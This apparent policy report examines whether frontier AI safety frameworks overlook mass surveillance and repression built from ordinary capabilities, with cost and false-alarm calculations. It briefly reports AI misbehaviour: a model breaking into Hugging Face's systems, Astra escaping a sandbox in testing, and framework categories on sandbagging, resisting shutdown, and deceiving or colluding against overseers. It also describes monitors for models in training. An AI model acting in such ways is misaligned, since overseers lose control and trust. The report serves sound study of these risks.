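# Do frontier safety frameworks neglect the harms of ordinary AI capabilities used at scale?

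## What frontier safety frameworks are, and what a mundane capability is

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI states which severe risks from its most capable models it assesses and how it will address them. About a dozen companies have published one, including Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework), and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). In most frameworks, the company names a few ways a model could help cause a catastrophe, describes the level of ability at which each becomes realistic, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level. These mostly involve biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that accelerate AI research or escape human control.

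AI can also do large-scale harm with abilities far below those levels. A security service that records a country's phone calls needs software to transcribe and translate them and to sort the callers by their opinion of the government. Transcription, translation and sorting are routine commercial functions, and performing them well does not bring a model any closer to a framework's thresholds.

### How a framework works

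The company begins by choosing threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes an area of ability a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, one of which is that nobody could already cause the same outcome with existing tools. OpenAI measures each Tracked Category at every major release.

The company then sets a capability threshold for each threat, which is a level of model ability dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI sets two levels in each category. "High" means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means it opens a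 new route with no ready precedent.

Evaluators then test the model with examination questions and practical exercises, and sometimes run trials to see how much it helps novices with a task. They want to measure uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the tools it would otherwise have. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline. For help to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Evaluators also have to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that underestimates the model gives false reassurance.

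If the model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model. The company can train it to refuse dangerous requests, use filters to block dangerous exchanges, and restrict access to vetted customers.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Developers therefore judge their own models at nearly every step, though some invite outside reviewers.

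OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with its GPT-6 Astra model. The threat was cyberattack, and the threshold was the Critical level, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the next stages. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold,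 delayed parts of its development and release, and strengthened its defences. In one set of tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

OpenAI did take users' identity into account when it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. But these were safeguards, applied after the model's ability had already triggered the procedure. If Astra had been mediocre at hacking, it would not have reached the Critical level, whatever customers planned to do with it.

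### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a company with such a framework in general states in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without further protection, and commits to add that protection or stop when those conditions arise.

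Governments soon took up the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), which 16 companies had signed and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks become intolerable, and publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Pistillo notes that 17 Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments.

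The deadline led more companies to publish frameworks. In August 2024 METR had three to compare. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds; those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. The December 2025 edition still listed the same twelve companies.

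Since then, the frameworks have shaped legislation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers also borrowed the frameworks' design. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The voluntary frameworks keep changing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, arguing that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels the framework described.

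### Kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is one of several possible triggers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes four in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's current policy adds a fifth, the usage threshold.

| Kind of threshold | What triggers action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computation that goes into training a model | A rule that applies to every model above a fixed number of training operations |
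| Capability | What the model can do | The model can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen |
| Risk | The estimated probability and size of the harm | In aviation, a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour |
| Outcome | The model's contribution to a specified disaster | The model would uniquely enable a small, unskilled group to produce a known chemical weapon |
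| Usage | How people use or rely on the model, or what access they give it | An AI company relies heavily on a model and lets it work on the training of its successors |

Compute is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommends compute only as a first filter. A risk threshold comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can set one because they have long records of failures, but nobody has comparable data for frontier AI. Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise, because evaluators can measure capabilities more easily than risks, and capabilities indicate danger better than training compute does.

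The Forum also warns that this compromise has a drawback, because capability thresholds used alone may miss contextual factors about how people use a system after release. We can call these factors "deployment context": who uses a system, on whom, with what data, at what scale, with what power to act and under what oversight. A translation model would get the same score on a capability test whether a tourist or a secret police force used it.

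Pistillo points out that a footnote in the Seoul commitments allows companies to define thresholds using deployment contexts. Anthropic has partly done this. The table of thresholds in its policy has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act on their own. The danger in that entry is sabotage by the AI system itself, but the entry is a precedent for a trigger that depends partly on how people deploy a model.

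### Mundane capabilities and the harms they can serve

A mundane capability is an ability that is already widely available and crosses no framework threshold. Examples include translating, summarising and classifying text, transcribing speech, and matching one person's records across several databases.

The word "mundane" describes only the ability, not the harm. A list of names and addresses is ordinary, but a secret police force can use a list of dissidents' names and addresses to find and imprison them. Three such harms need definitions.

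Mass surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about a large population without individual suspicion, as when police transcribe every phone call in a province rather than tap one suspect's phone under a warrant. Population monitoring is the continuous tracking and scoring of a whole population or group. It goes beyond surveillance by keeping a growing file and a score on each person for officials to consult. Automated repression is the use of AI to select people for punishment, censorship or restriction because of their politics, beliefs or identity. It may draw on mass surveillance or population monitoring but requires neither. For example, a censor can use a text classifier to find and delete critical posts as they appear, without keeping a file on anyone.

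What counts as a mundane capability changes over time, for two reasons. The first is that models improve and good models spread, so an ability that only a few laboratories can offer one year may soon be a standard feature of cheap software. Pistillo observed in early 2025 that some sets of capabilities were becoming easier and cheaper to produce, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported a training cost of under six million dollars for a model that it said surpassed leading American systems on several benchmarks.

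The other reason is that companies revise their thresholds, so an ability can drop out of a framework without any change in what models can do. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, for example, and the 2025 version does not. The definition has two parts so that a rare and dangerous ability does not count as mundane just because a company has removed it from its framework.

"Already widely available" is also vaguer than it looks. Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, an outcome counts as new if it could not have been achieved with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A government in 2021 could certainly have had one conversation transcribed, translated and judged for disloyalty, but it is much more doubtful that it could have done this for every conversation in the country at a price it would pay. A mundane capability can therefore produce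 an arguably new outcome, and a framework that assesses only the capability will record no change.

### Three claims in the word "neglect"

The complaint that frontier safety frameworks neglect these harms runs together three claims, which call for different evidence.

One version of the complaint is that the frameworks omit these harms. Reading the documents can settle this, and the first indications support it. METR's December 2025 table of the threats that each of the twelve companies covers doesn't list surveillance for any of them. The closest entries are for unlawful discrimination, at Nvidia and Cohere.

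A company may deal with a harm outside its framework, so leaving the harm out does not show that the company does nothing about it. Anthropic writes in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and assigns other concerns to its usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with its models) and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework but, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, handles it through its specification of how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Whether such measures work depends on what the rules forbid and how they are enforced, including whether the company can see violations and what happens when the customer is a government.

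The remaining claim is that these harms belong in the frameworks. This is a disagreement about design, since a reader could accept that the frameworks omit surveillance and still think they are right to. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar for severity. A practical objection is that one company's decision to hold back a model will not keep an ability from a determined government if that ability is already for sale everywhere.

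On the other hand, developers use the frameworks to set out how findings about danger affect decisions about release, and lawmakers have built on them, so whatever the companies leave out may stay out of the law too. Some of the critics Pistillo surveys want the frameworks to cover more types of risk, including present-day ones, and to take account of deployment contexts. How much including surveillance would achieve depends partly on how well the frameworks restrain the risks they already cover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' updated frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

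## What the published frameworks track

The claim that the frameworks omit surveillance is the easiest part of the complaint to check, because the companies publish the documents. The companies also revise them often. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and the fifth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its Frontier AI Framework.

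OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, sets out how the company defines and manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties, mainly under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

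None of these four companies names mass surveillance, population monitoring or automated repression among the threats it tracks.

| Company | Framework, version and date | Threats tracked | What triggers action | Surveillance or repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Capability or usage thresholds | Not tracked; nearest are clauses on the balance of power and on insiders |
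| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | Not tracked; nearest is a cyber threshold that depends partly on scale |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Risk tiers that describe capabilities | Not tracked; nearest is manipulation of public opinion |
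| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | "Critical" and "Tracked" Capability Levels | Not tracked; nearest is harmful manipulation |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack, including mass fraud; loss of control | How much the model would contribute to a defined catastrophe | Not among the three risk areas; nearest is mass fraud |
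| Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Frontier Governance Framework, Frontier Model Safety Framework and Risk Management Framework, as METR listed them in December 2025 | Weapons, cyberattack and AI autonomy | Capability thresholds | Not tracked |
| Nvidia, Cohere | Frontier AI Risk Assessment and Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, as METR listed them in December 2025 | Mainly risks specific to a domain of use | No capability thresholds | Not tracked; nearest is unlawful discrimination |

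Nvidia and Cohere depart furthest from the usual pattern. Both emphasise the risks of AI in particular domains, which is why their lists include unlawful discrimination. Discrimination overlaps with automated repression when officials use a model to single out members of an ethnic or religious group. But the word "unlawful" limits the protection, because a government can make its persecution of a minority legal.

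The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found that unlawful surveillance receives less emphasis in company frameworks. The companies with the most advanced models leave surveillance off their lists of tracked threats.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic lists its thresholds in a four-row table. Each row describes a dangerous kind of AI system, the protections Anthropic plans for it, and the more ambitious protections Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

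Two rows cover chemical and biological weapons. In the row on non-novel weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training. For models past that point, Anthropic plans to screen conversations with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content), exempt trusted users where appropriate, and pay outsiders who find ways around the screening. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument would probably require restrictions on what the model will do, or quick detection of usage policy breaches, along with evidence that users can't reliably get around these measures.

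So Anthropic already treats enforcement of its usage policy as a safeguard that needs a strong supporting case, at least for weapons. Using a model to sort citizens by their political opinions might also break a usage policy, but no row in the table requires a comparable case that Anthropic would notice a customer doing this.

The row on novel weapons covers those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the human experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such teams are also better at stealing models, so Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the weights.

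The other companies draw similar lines. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making a biological weapon when connected to laboratory equipment. Meta distinguishes small groups of low or moderate skill, who might obtain known weapons, from highly skilled groups, who might produce more damaging or entirely new ones. A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level if it helps actors with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale.

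In nearly all these scenarios, the attackers lack expertise and the model supplies it. But a security service that wants to eavesdrop on a whole country already has translators, just too few of them. A threshold for scarce expertise will not detect the risk from a model that does ordinary work in large volumes.

### Cyberattack and fraud

Scale matters more in the thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by carrying out attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. One harm OpenAI associates with this level is more attacks of the kinds that already happen. OpenAI thus accepts that a large increase in familiar cyberattacks can amount to a new danger, even if the model doesn't invent a new kind of attack.

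Meta goes further and lists large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams as one of its three catastrophic outcomes under cybersecurity. In Meta's scenario, criminals use AI to choose victims, write to them, win their trust over a long period and move the money, at much lower cost than they could without frontier AI. Meta says, for example, that a model might create and run tens of thousands of realistic accounts across several platforms, or might launder the proceeds through chains of bank and cryptocurrency accounts with little human help.

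Evading money-laundering controls at that scale is hardly a mundane capability. But picking likely victims from a list, writing friendly messages and keeping up a conversation for weeks are close to mundane, and Meta includes them because automation removes the limit that human labour used to set. An automated system for finding and questioning dissidents would have a similar structure, with few operators, many targets and a low cost per target. Fraud is easier for evaluators to measure because they can add up the money lost. Still, Meta's scenario shows that a frontier safety framework can include a harm that comes largely from doing ordinary things to very many people.

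The cyber thresholds also cover part of surveillance directly. A state that wants to read the messages on a journalist's phone may need to hack it, and safeguards against hacking would make a model less useful for this. These safeguards matter much less when the state can get the data without hacking, for instance because it runs the telephone network or can order a company to hand over its records.

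None of the four rows in Anthropic's table covers cyberattacks. In a separate proposal for regulating frontier developers, Anthropic does prioritize offensive cyber operations, along with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Surveillance is not in the table or among the proposal's priorities.

### Automated research and loss of control

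The remaining rows in Anthropic's table concern AI systems themselves. The row on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that might sabotage the people who rely on them. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later to systems in government. Although the row mentions government, the threat it describes is a disobedient system, so it would not cover a model that faithfully compiles a list of dissidents for the ministry that deployed it.

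The row on automated research covers AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automation.

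Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. If computing power and the efficiency of using it each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, which a developer progressing at the doubled rate would achieve in one.

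OpenAI's equivalent category is AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

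Google DeepMind has one level for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. A second level applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past. The trigger for this second level is an observed effect of the model's use. Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration works similarly. Both companies can apply such tests because the use takes place in their own laboratories, where they can observe it. They can see much less of what an outside user, such as an interior ministry, does with a model.

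Meta approaches loss of control through the failure of safeguards, asking whether developers could lose the ability to understand a system before deployment or to oversee it in operation. This too assumes that the danger begins when people stop controlling the AI, whereas with surveillance the danger may come from the people who control it.

### Threats the companies have not yet settled

A company can take a threat seriously without being ready to set a threshold for it. OpenAI has a second list for this purpose, the "Research Categories", which contains areas that don't meet its criteria for tracking but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for them, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. There are five:

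- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging is deliberate or systematic underperformance in tests, which would make the results unreliable.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards covers deception, sabotage and collusion with the AI systems that are supposed to oversee the model.
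- The nuclear and radiological category covers help with creating such threats without detection.

Surveillance is not among the five categories, though it would have fit naturally if OpenAI considered it a potential source of severe harm that nobody yet knows how to measure. Four of the categories concern what a model might do without direction or against its overseers, and the fifth covers another type of weapon.

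The definition of severe harm helps explain the absence. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If a government used AI to identify and imprison a hundred thousand critics, the imprisonment would count as severe harm only if the resulting deaths, injuries or economic losses reached those thresholds.

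OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets far lower thresholds than its Preparedness Framework, but they still measure deaths and money. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The words "single incident" fit an explosion better than years of surveillance. OpenAI presents these figures as examples within a broader definition, so it could add other kinds of harm. It has added harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. These harms are political, but they come from influencing people rather than monitoring them.

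Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in its April 2026 framework update to cover risks that are significant but less than severe. It set one for weapons and another for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. It says that it may add more levels and that it continues to look for other domains of severe risk. With this lower tier, surveillance need not be left out just because its harm falls short of a catastrophe, but Google DeepMind has so far used the tier only for threats already on its main list.

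Meta comes closest to explaining the omission. It acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly reversible, calls them serious, and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes" outside its framework. Population monitoring fits that description because governments usually build such systems over years, connecting one database after another, and the catastrophe may not happen at any single moment.

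### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's list may change because the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Most of the current document dates from 2023, according to Axios. The findings about Astra made the rewrite more urgent, as did a security breach in summer 2026, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

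According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wants the rewrite to combine monitoring of models, alignment (making them behave as intended) and security measures that limit what they can reach, across both training and deployment. OpenAI has already isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and expanded its monitoring of models in training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing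 power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI also wants the new framework to reflect "the environments in which [future models] operate". The environments it discusses in the announcement are mainly the computer systems where it trains and tests models, and it doesn't mention the institutions that might buy access to the models. The planned changes would extend the framework to earlier stages of development, further from customers' use of the models.

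OpenAI continued to use the current version after the announcement, applying it on 1 September when it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

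### Clauses that come near surveillance

A few provisions in the existing frameworks deal with political power, and a company could build on them. The broadest is in Anthropic's row on automated research, which lists "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as one of the dangers. Anthropic is worried that a state or company with automated researchers could overtake its rivals in weapons or other technology. But a government that uses AI to monitor its own citizens may gain a great deal of power over them without automated researchers and without affecting the balance between countries. Anthropic recognises in this clause that a concentration of power can be catastrophic, but a model that only transcribes and classifies would never trigger it.

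Anthropic's general definition of catastrophic risk is slightly broader, covering the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A dictatorship that AI had made impossible to remove could arguably qualify as an existential threat. Ordinary political surveillance would be harder to include, because its usual purpose is to keep a regime stable.

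The same row covers misuse by insiders. Anthropic recommends that, once a model reaches the research threshold, developers ensure that even malicious employees with the highest levels of access cannot use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by staff.

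This is the provision most clearly directed at powerful people who have legitimate access to a model, as a government customer does. The controls could cover an employee who secretly used an internal model to track political opponents, if the company considered the harm catastrophic, but they would not cover a police force with a contract, because it is a customer. Google DeepMind is currently less concerned about insiders. It says it monitors for future risks of this kind but considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for the misuse levels it has defined.

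When Google DeepMind judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that small, private deployments can be much less dangerous than large or public ones. This makes sense for weapons, since fewer users usually means fewer potential attackers. For surveillance, a small deployment can be more dangerous than a large one, because a model deployed privately to one interior ministry may affect everyone in the country. If the company extended its framework to surveillance, it would have to count the people whose data the model processes as well as the people who use it.

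Google DeepMind considers the size of a deployment only after a model has reached one of its capability levels, so it would not consider size for a model with only mundane capabilities. A model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the scenarios in the framework. Similarly, Meta requires no specific protections against its listed catastrophes for models in its lowest risk category. Both companies have other policies that may still restrict these models.

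## How ordinary capabilities add up to mass surveillance

A government can assemble a mass surveillance system entirely from models in these low-risk categories, because no single step is difficult. The number of people required stopped most governments from building one. Suppose the security service in a country of 10 million wants to know who opposes the government. It has to collect what people write and say, turn it into searchable text, work out who produced each record, sort the records by content, decide who deserves attention, and act against the people it selects.

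### From collection to action

Governments once relied on informers, officers who followed suspects, and technicians who tapped one telephone line at a time to collect information about people. Phones, cameras, payment systems and social networks now produce records as a by-product of ordinary life, and AI adds little to collection. The main constraint is access. Encryption hides the content of many messages, foreign platforms may refuse to hand over data, and in some countries a court has to approve the request. But governments can also buy data, including phone location records, from brokers. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) cites one broker's dataset with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million American phones.

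Security services used to need people to transcribe and translate tapped calls, including staff who understood any minority language they monitored. Speech recognition and machine translation now do most of this work. They still perform poorly on noisy lines, strong dialects and languages with few recordings to train on, and they can't recover the meaning of a code word that two friends agreed on in private.

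Each record then has to be linked to a person. Clerks did this with card indexes, comparing names and addresses by hand. Simple software is enough if every record includes the person's identity number. AI helps when the records lack a shared number, for instance when a name is spelled three ways or someone posts under a pseudonym. Shared phones and common names still cause mistakes, and one wrong link puts a stranger's words into a person's file, where they remain for every later stage.

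How a state keeps its records also matters, because a state that has already merged its registers needs less AI to link them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments and police forces use, in countries from the United States to China. It identifies centralising administrative data and using it for policing and political punishment as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices.

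Officers used to classify material by reading it. Keyword filters took over some of this work, followed by statistical classifiers, which somebody had to train on many hand-sorted examples for each new topic. A language model needs only a description of the category, perhaps with a few examples. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, note that researchers had already shown this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at an accuracy good enough for many practical tasks. An official can widen the search overnight from calls for a strike to jokes about the president. Irony and quotation still cause errors. For example, a person who forwards a leaflet to mock it can look like a supporter. "Disloyalty" also has no agreed definition, so nobody can measure how accurately a model detects it.

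Analysts once ranked suspects by memory and intuition, but software can now score the whole population every night, and a language model can summarise each file for officers. The scores are only as accurate as the evidence about who turned out to be a real opponent. A secret police force has poor evidence of this because frightened people confess to things they did not do, and the police may never hear of the opponents their system missed.

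Action is the hardest stage to automate. Software can delete a post, freeze a bank account or refuse to sell a train ticket on its own, but an arrest requires police officers. Officials who act on the system's output could also catch its mistakes if they check that output first. Sania and colleagues found that users often did not follow the required procedures, which made human oversight ineffective.

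### The price of reading everything

In the past, a state that wanted to watch everyone had to pay, train and trust an enormous number of watchers, any of whom might leak secrets or sympathise with the people they watched. It therefore had to choose its targets, and most people were safe because watching them was not worth an officer's time.

A rough calculation shows how much this has changed. Suppose that each of the 10 million people sends 50 messages a day, and that a message is 40 tokens long. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.)

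- 10 million people × 50 messages = 500 million messages a day
- 500 million messages × 40 tokens = 20 billion tokens a day

Someone who needs 10 seconds to read and judge a message can handle 2,880 in an eight-hour day. The service would need about 174,000 readers, or 1.7% of the population, working every day of the year. A model that costs $0.10 per million tokens can read the same messages for $2,000 a day. Even at $10 a day each, the human readers would cost about 870 times as much.

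That price is realistic. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 range, and half as much for work that could wait. The full bill would be higher because the service would also pay for instructions and the model's answers. If the service sent messages in groups of 100, with 500 tokens of instructions per group, and the model wrote five tokens about each message at the output price of $0.50 per million, the total would be $3,500 a day, or $1,750 at the lower rate.

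Processing speech costs far more than processing the messages, but a government could still afford it. If everyone in the country also made one five-minute call a day, the service would have 50 million minutes of audio, enough to occupy about 104,000 full-time listeners. At OpenAI's cheapest transcription price of $0.003 a minute, transcribing it would cost $150,000 a day. The estimates for messages and speech both exclude the cost of obtaining and storing the data and paying the engineers and officers who run the system.

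Prices have also been falling quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, by roughly 80% to $0.20 per million tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Before that cut, using the model to read the 500 million messages would have cost about $20,000 a day.

Epoch AI, a research group, has measured the longer trend and found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years after a level of performance first appears. The slower rate probably fits message sorting better, because models have been able to do it for years. When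 sorting costs only $2,000 a day, further price cuts would hardly change a government's decision. They matter more for expensive work, such as having an AI system investigate one person in depth.

### What false alarms cost, and whom

A government that can use AI to read a whole population's messages cheaply will get a long list of suspects. Suppose it monitors 10 million people, and 1,000 of them really are organising against it. If the system detects 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will list about 101,000 people, of whom only 990 are organisers.

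| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 100,980 flags are correct, or just under 1%. The system is usually right about any one person, but innocent people outnumber the targets by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

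The example also assumes that the system makes one judgement about each person. If it judged each message separately and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a day would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 40%, of at least one false flag, assuming independent errors. If every user sent that many, the system would wrongly flag about four million people that day.

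A police force that answers to the courts could do little with such a list. An officer seeking a search warrant would have to admit to the judge that the person named in it was 99% likely to be innocent. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 2,100 officers a full day, and every wrongful raid could lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story.

A regime that wants to intimidate people has less reason to care whether the system picks the right ones. It needs no warrant, and tens of thousands of innocent people will tell their friends and families that they were questioned. Sania and colleagues use the term "anticipatory repression" for coercion, intimidation and harassment that a state carries out in advance to keep control. They say technologies that pick out possible dissenters contribute to self-censorship and discourage people from taking part in politics. This can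 happen even if the system picks the wrong people.

The system can deter opposition even though nearly everyone on its list is innocent, because each person's risk of being punished still depends heavily on their behaviour. In this example, an organiser has a 99% chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 1% chance, so staying out of politics cuts a person's risk by a factor of 99.

AI can also shorten the list of flagged people by checking it again. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep about 980 of the real targets and only 1,000 of the innocent people, so nearly half the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because two models will often misclassify the same sarcastic message. Checking other records about the same person would help more, since their errors would have different sources.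 False alarms therefore protect people less as it becomes easier to look closely at each suspect.

### Assembling purchased records

AI may let a government conduct mass surveillance without intercepting any messages. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument on 26 February 2026, during a dispute over the terms on which the US Department of War could use the company's models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A record that places a phone near a clinic or shows a search for a divorce lawyer may be harmless alone, but Amodei argued that AI can combine such records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life—automatically and at massive scale". In Amodei's view, such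 surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

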